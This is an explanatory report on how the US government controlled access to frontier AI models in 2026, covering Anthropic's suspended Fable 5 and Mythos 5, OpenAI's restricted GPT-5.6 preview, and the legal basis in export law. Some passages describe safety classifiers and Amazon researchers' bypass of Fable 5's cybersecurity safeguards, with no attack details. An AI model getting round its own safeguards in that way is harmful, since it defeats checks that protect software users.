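# Government control over access to frontier AI models and the advantage of approved companies

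## What does it mean for a government to gate a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Gating a model means requiring someone's permission to release or use it. Often the company that built the model gives or withholds that permission, but in government gating, an official does. This became a practical issue in the United States in 2026, when federal officials influenced which companies could use new models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, although Congress had passed no law requiring a license for an AI model.

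### How a model reaches its users

Developers tend to release a frontier model in steps. Their own staff use it first, a stage that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, calls internal deployment. Next, a limited set of outside organizations, often called trusted partners, get access before the public. Then the developer opens a paid interface, usually an API (application programming interface), that lets customers' software send requests to the model. Customers pay by the amount of text going in and coming out. In the last step, general release, anyone can sign up, typically through an app. The steps can overlap. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, the chosen partners reached them through the API and the company's coding tool, Codex, while ordinary ChatGPT users waited.

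Gating began with AI companies rather than governments. OpenAI introduced "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use for disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The largest version became available 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of release timing.

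At each of these steps, a hosted model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send text and receive text, but never hold the model itself. A developer can instead publish the weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run it outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, sets out seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the important change comes when the weights become downloadable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do before that point: update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke a customer's access, or shut the system down. Once the weights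 can be downloaded, the developer can no longer do any of these things.

A developer can cut off access to a hosted model quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a government directive concerning two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was switching both off for every customer, which it said affected hundreds of millions of people (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Developers can't do the same with weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

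However, people who can download a model may not be able to run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot offered hosted access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Its deployment guidance recommends linking at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that the download alone is of little use to anyone without such a cluster. A government that cannot recall the weights may therefore still have some influence over who can run them.

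### Why the question became urgent in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it generally because the model was so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, Mythos Preview could on its own discover and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic had been cautious even before it knew about this ability. It let staff use an early version widely from February 24 only after a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company.

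The examples Anthropic published included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In all, the company counted thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Because a tool that finds such flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether to patch them or to break in, Anthropic gave defenders early access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program it announced that day, gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

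Anthropic also warned that such capabilities would soon spread to other developers, and within weeks Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos. According to the same article, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's AI safety order on his first day in office, but fifteen months later his White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models before their release.

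RUSI's commentary plays down the novelty of what Anthropic did, describing it as the consolidation of a business model that dates from GPT-2. That seems right about the company, but the government's view changed. A private decision about one model convinced officials that access to a whole class of models was a matter of national security and that they should have a say in it.

### Five points at which a government can intervene

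There are several places along a model's path to its users where an official can step in.

- The model's release: officials can ask or order a developer to hold a model back, or to let them examine it before anyone else outside the company.
- The customer list: officials can clear or reject the particular companies that will use a model during a preview, as they did with GPT-5.6.
- The user's nationality: officials can bar foreign nationals from a model wherever they are, as the June directive to Anthropic did.
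- Purchases by government: agencies can decline to buy a developer's models, or label the developer a risk, as the Pentagon did when it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk."
- Computing power: officials can limit who may buy or rent the chips needed to train and run large models.

These controls differ in precision. A customer list can admit one bank and leave out its competitor. A nationality rule is much less precise, because the developer has to know each user's nationality. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling the models for Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal checks on users' nationality.

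These controls also differ in how well they work after a model's weights are published. Once anyone can download the model, there is no customer list to approve and no account to check for nationality. A government can still restrict chips and refuse to buy products built on the model. But release can't be undone, so any limit on who can obtain an open-weight model has to be imposed beforehand.

### Choice, request and requirement

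Who gates a model matters as much as where it is gated. The weakest grade of government control is none at all, where the developer decides for itself whether to restrict access, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview. According to a footnote in the system card, even the company's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the decision. A developer can also reverse its own choice, and in October 2026 Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing arrangement with a wider program to which security professionals can apply.

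A "voluntary" government request is a stronger form of gating. In late June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request" and that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

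A company has no such freedom under a legal requirement. Anthropic complied with the June directive even though it disputed the grounds, arguing that the weakness officials had found in Fable 5's safeguards was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

The government clearly distinguishes the three grades in its own documents. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary process for reviewing models and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. In practice, however, the grades overlap for several reasons.

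Most obviously, the officials who make the request can also issue orders. RUSI's commentary observes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded," and OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic received its directive. Even before that, people at leading AI companies had told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." But fear probably isn't the only reason OpenAI agreed. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

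The parties also describe the same procedure differently. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. In a memo to staff reported by The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer." OpenAI told reporters that it supplies names and the government gives feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) paired a CNBC report that partner lists now needed government approval with a White House reply that it gives no approvals and that participation is voluntary. Notice, feedback and approval are very different in law, but they may have the same effect on a company waiting to hear whether it is on the list.

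Even a developer's own choice can move toward the other grades. Anthropic was already in discussions with US officials about Mythos Preview when it announced the model, and its warnings gave officials a reason to act. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads a presidential technology council, blamed those warnings. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos."

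Observers have described the result as a form of licensing. Speaking to Fortune, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime," and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the term de facto licensing, which fits a situation where no law requires permission but developers act as if they need it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the executive order as stopping short of formal licensing and raises the opposite worry, that major developers might decline to take part. The clearest test of these views would be for a developer to refuse a request and release its model anyway. OpenAI, with a model ready to sell, judged that cooperating was the fastest route to a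 broad release.

A legal requirement is the harshest of the three grades, but it gives a company something to challenge in court. A request may come with no published criteria and no appeal. Critics cited by Roytburg and Nolan argue that this lets officials discriminate between companies and leaves those they turn away with no recourse.

### The firms affected

Of the three kinds of firm that gating affects, developers are the most visible. They pay to build a model and lose sales for as long as they cannot offer it, while their competitors continue to sell.

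Most large customers get a developer's models through cloud hosts and resellers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms, and Mythos Preview appeared on Amazon's as a "gated research preview" on the day of the announcement (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Consulting companies also belong in this group when they build products on a model for their clients, as Tata Consultancy Services is doing with Claude for banks, hospitals and public agencies. When a model becomes unavailable, these firms can no longer sell what they had planned to offer on top of it.

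Business users are by far the largest group and have the least say. A software company or a bank may suddenly lose access to a model it relies on, or be unable to buy a better model that a competitor already has.

Some firms are in more than one group. Google develops its own frontier models, hosts Anthropic's, and had early use of Mythos Preview as a launch partner. A decision about who may use a model can therefore help a company in one line of business and hurt it in another. The companies in all three groups are among the largest in the industry.

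One question is who gets access to a gated model. Around 20 companies had access when the GPT-5.6 preview opened, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and outsiders could not easily learn why those companies were chosen. In August, the White House completed its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

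The second question is how much admission is worth to a company. RUSI's commentary suggests that being a trusted partner may have commercial value apart from any gain in security. That value should depend on how long other firms have to wait and how good a substitute they can get in the meantime. Altman hoped to keep the GPT-5.6 preview to a couple of weeks, which would give an approved company only a modest lead. Early access could be worth much more if the wait were longer and the model had no close rival.

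## Which legal powers can decide who may use a model?

No American statute sets out who may use an AI model. In 2026, officials who wanted to influence access had to rely on an executive order, testing agreements signed by developers, and export law. Of these, only export law let them issue binding orders to developers. Agencies could also refuse to buy a developer's products, but that power covers only government work.

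| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | What it can compel | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | A model's cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| Testing agreement | A developer signs one | The developer and the Commerce Department | Only the access that the developer agreed to give | No approval decision to appeal |
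| Export-control letter | Commerce finds a security risk in exports of an item | Commerce Department | A license before any export, on pain of prosecution | Narrow |

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals with frontier models. Section 3(a), as printed in the Federal Register, requires several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science and technology adviser. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at designing pathogens.

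The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria as they usually can on a federal standard. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so the agencies decide how much a developer learns.

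Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with officials to select those partners. The 30 days end before the partner preview begins, and the order sets no limit on how long the preview may last. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a month-long preview would keep its model off the open market for two months.

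The government had considered asking for more. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, leaked accounts of a draft in May described government access to models 90 days before public launch, while some companies argued for 14 days. The administration also reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

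Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." That restriction applies only to "this section," and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Officials can therefore still require a license under another law, as Commerce did ten days later.

Section 5(c) of the order also states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company left off a list of trusted partners could not sue under the order. The company would also struggle to show that officials had not followed their own rules, because the White House still had not published the finished framework when Conner wrote in mid-October.

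Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, found no penalty for staying out of the executive order's framework, but warned that doing so might hurt a company's chances of winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from think tanks with different politics, both call the result de facto licensing. That overstates what the order's text does, because the pressure on developers comes from officials' other powers.

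### Testing agreements

Developers had begun giving the government early access to their models before the order. During the Biden administration, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to similar reviews by Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). ITPro reported that the announcement disappeared from the department's website within days.

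These agreements let government testers examine a model, but they do not let CAISI hold back a release or choose a developer's customers. The Washington Examiner reported that officials were not blocking releases. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that CAISI has studied what models can do with their safeguards removed, but no published standard links a finding to a restriction.

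The government probably relies on signatures because the executive branch lacks clear authority to make pre-release vetting mandatory. Dean Ball discussed the reasons for this gap in a May conversation published by Lawfare. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. A developer that shares a model with CAISI therefore has reason to care what its testers find, even though they cannot restrict anything themselves.

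### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily, the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether they need a license.

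The bureau can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a single company that a particular kind of transaction now requires a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and they often come before broader public restrictions.

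A company that ignores such a letter could face criminal charges. Willfully violating an order or license requirement under the act is a crime, as the Justice Department has stated in a court filing. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter Anthropic received on June 12 explicitly raised the possibility of such charges.

Commerce required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, rather than naming a few suspect buyers. The legal tool was familiar, but Just Security called the breadth of this use unprecedented.

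That included people living in the United States, because of a rule on "deemed exports." Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in Texas needs a license to send a chip design to India, it also needs one to show the design to an Indian engineer in its Texas office. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

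### Why a nationality rule stopped service for Americans

The deemed-export rule suits companies that know who receives their technology, but AI developers usually don't. A developer can see which account sent a request and perhaps which country it came from, but not the citizenship of the person typing. Many requests don't even come from a person's own account. Greenberg Traurig warned that the duty to comply could extend to requests sent through an API, to models built into a company's internal tools, and to autonomous agents that pass prompts along. If a single analyst on a work visa used the model at an American bank, the developer could be in breach.

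Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, had built its platform on Fable 5. It employed Canadian developers who worked remotely from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Even an accurate check of Legion's nationality would not have identified these developers.

Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the models could also lock out some of the developer's own researchers who were needed to fix the weakness that worried the government. Because criminal penalties were possible, a complete shutdown was the safe response.

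Commerce could then decide who regained access. In a June 26 letter, it dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Export law governs which foreigners may receive American technology, but here it determined which American companies could use an American product, because Anthropic could not safely serve those that Commerce had not listed.

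### Is using a hosted model an export?

The arrangement depends on whether a developer exports anything when someone types a prompt and reads the reply, which the regulations do not make clear. Rozenshtein separates what could be controlled into the weights, the model's outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself, and giving them to a foreign national would probably count as releasing it. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who work with them directly but not ordinary users.

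A control on a model's outputs would reach its users. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, so an answer containing that information might be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two problems with applying this theory to the June letter. First, the letter imposed its requirement on the models by name, without mentioning individual outputs or identifying the controlled items they might help someone build. Second, a ban on all access would mostly restrict answers that do not exist yet.

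The remaining issue is access itself, which the government cut off. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology to a foreign person. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A person using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

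Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. This can copy some of the model's abilities without access to its weights, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release if enough of it lets a user extract the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code, which computers run, to source code, which people can read, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the similar possibility of distillation should turn a chat session into a release.

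Congress and the bureau have also acted as if remote access needed its own rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. In November the bureau issued a remote access rule for hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule rests on a more conventional legal theory, since a chip is a physical item that someone ships, and it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

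Commerce could have avoided some of this trouble by putting models on its public control list. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the Biden administration began to do so in January 2025 with a rule that covered closed model weights. Even that rule did not control ordinary conversations with a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying that the rule "stifled American innovation."

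### Did Commerce have the authority?

The strongest argument that Commerce exceeded its powers concerns the meaning of "export". Legion sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the directive. It argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to TechRadar and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

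Commerce also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the directive applied to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the directive's factual basis in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

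A broader objection is the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports government approval of dangerous models but concludes that Congress would need to pass a law giving an agency that power. If the objection succeeds against a public licensing program, it should be at least as serious for a private letter based on a law written for exports.

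In the government's defense, the act allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security, and Commerce cited that provision in its letter. Congress has also apparently accepted the bureau's power to define exports to include deemed exports. Hoefer observes that a capability cannot be called back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of new danger may act too late. These arguments help explain why Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible. But they justify the speed of the government's action better than its scope, because even an interim export control requires an export.

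The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, might not have served Commerce better. It covers a wider range of transactions than export law, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it bars controls on "informational materials," which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is a weaker foundation than export law.

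### Can a court review the decision?

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. Congress exempted the main functions of the Export Control Reform Act from those provisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821), so a company generally cannot win in court by showing that the Commerce Department skipped notice and comment or gave weak reasons.

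Courts can probably still hear some claims despite the exemption. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court considered a similar exemption in an older export law and held that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded the power Congress gave them. Legion's central argument, that using a hosted model is not an export, is a claim that officials exceeded that power. A court would be much less likely to hear a complaint that Anthropic's safeguards were better than Commerce believed.

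The best defense of these limits is that export decisions often rest on intelligence that officials cannot discuss in public and may need to act on within hours. Judges are poorly equipped to review a finding about what a foreign military could do with a model. This defense is less persuasive when the dispute is over the meaning of a word in the statute, because judges interpret statutes routinely.

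Timing may matter more than any of these rules, because a restriction can do lasting commercial damage within a few weeks, and the government can lift it before a court reaches a decision. The government can then argue that nothing is left to decide. It did this in an earlier fight over export controls on files for 3-D-printed guns, arguing for dismissal because the agency no longer regulated the files under the challenged rules (Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). That was one week after Legion filed its suit, so the government could easily make the same argument.

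### Does the First Amendment protect access to a model?

The free-speech argument starts with encryption. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, argued that the requirement restrained his speech. Courts agreed that source code can be protected expression because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, and its decision never became binding precedent. Other courts later protected code too, in *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, but let the government regulate what the code does.

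Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment does not protect model weights. Nobody reads trillions of parameters to learn what their author thinks, so weights resemble object code. The case for protecting outputs is stronger. A person who uses a model to write an essay is still speaking, and the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. A ban on access therefore affects speech even if the weights are not speech.

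The law remains unsettled on when the First Amendment covers computer code. In *Petition and Appendix Volume 1 of 2* (2026), filed in August, the petitioners asked the Supreme Court to resolve what they called an acknowledged split between appeals courts on this question.

If the First Amendment does apply, a rule requiring permission before release is a "prior restraint," a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts almost never allow the classic version, such as an order forbidding a newspaper to publish a story. They are more willing to allow administrative licensing with procedural protections, and Mark and Scher expect limits on a model's release or on API access to fall into this category. The government's best argument would be that it is regulating a tool for breaking into computers, regardless of any opinions the tool might also help people express.

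But courts treat administrative licensing more leniently because of its safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide within a short, fixed time, with prompt review by a court. A licensing law for frontier models could meet those conditions. The June directive came in a private letter, and six days later members of Congress were still asking who could lift it and by what criteria.

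## What happened when the United States restricted models in 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and had switched both off by Friday night. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to withhold the model from everyone else. Over the rest of the summer, officials worked on a standing process for future models.

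### The launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, according to the company's later account of the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. The company put Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, on general sale. In April, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company reversed this position in less than three months.

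Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model from answering when a request looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past the filter would most likely reach only harmless material. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

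Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. At least one part of the US government had therefore tested Fable 5's safeguards before the public could use it.

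The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business and was a launch partner in Glasswing. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies also gave warnings.

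### The June 12 order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that Anthropic received on the evening of June 12. It required Anthropic to apply for a license before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but he did not explain why the restriction was necessary. His department declined to comment to Bloomberg.

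Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, and several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

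The administration's side came out more slowly and mostly through the press. Two weeks later, Axios reported the administration's claim that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to take them seriously. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If those requests came before June 12, the order was the government's second step. Anthropic's June 12 statement mentions no such request.

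David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the government's alarm, was conciliatory in public. According to InfoQ, he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release, and that it wanted this "to happen as soon as possible."

Most of what the two sides say is compatible, because a company can respond badly even to a minor flaw. Anthropic was arguing about how severe the weakness was, specifically whether it gave an attacker anything that other public models did not. The administration seems to have been at least as concerned with whether the company would act on a warning.

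In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose." The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in early March. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as more punishment.

### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government began talking almost at once. They held virtual meetings over the following days, and on June 15 the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. Semafor described the talks as intense and daily.

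On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that there had been "significant progress" and that he now considered the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An attachment, Annex A, named the organizations that could have it without a license. Semafor reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

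The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while the version that Anthropic had made safe for general use stayed offline. This order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using each model rather than what it could do. They could check the organizations in Annex A one by one, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, ending a legal restriction that had lasted 18 days. Reuters first reported the decision, citing a person familiar with it, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick also confirmed it on X. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, though some accounts give the date as June 30, when the controls ended.

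Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If so, the department's own researchers disagreed with its secretary, who had found the protections inadequate in mid-June. Outsiders have little chance of checking this. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented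 the June executive order.

### What Anthropic promised

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed four commitments to the government.

- Early access: officials can test new models, along with their safeguards, before broad release if the models advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic will assign technical staff to work with the testers.
- Information: the company will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse. It will share its fixes for independent testing, and send the government its reports on threats before it publishes them.
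- Resources: Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- Standards: it will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

The first commitment is broader than the executive order, since it could cover a model unusually good at biology rather than hacking. But the commitments include no deadlines, amounts or penalties. Anthropic described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did not agree in any of them to let officials choose its customers.

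It is unclear how much these promises contributed to the end of the controls. The Next Web reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but gave no details. The government therefore connected the company's promises with the easing of restrictions, although the full terms may differ from the version on Anthropic's website. Anthropic had good reason to settle, since it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and Bove notes that investors would worry about the government being able to turn off the company's models at will.

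To avoid a repeat, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond the tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. With such a scale in June, the two sides could at least have argued about the same measurements, though Lutnick would still have had to decide what to do.

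The government still had a part in deciding who could use Mythos 5 after the controls ended. In the same June 30 post, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend the model to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad. It was seeking the government's agreement even though export law no longer required a license for any of these partners.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

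OpenAI had tried to avoid this kind of confrontation. It had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and Sam Altman discussed the model at the White House in early June. Axios reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to around 20.

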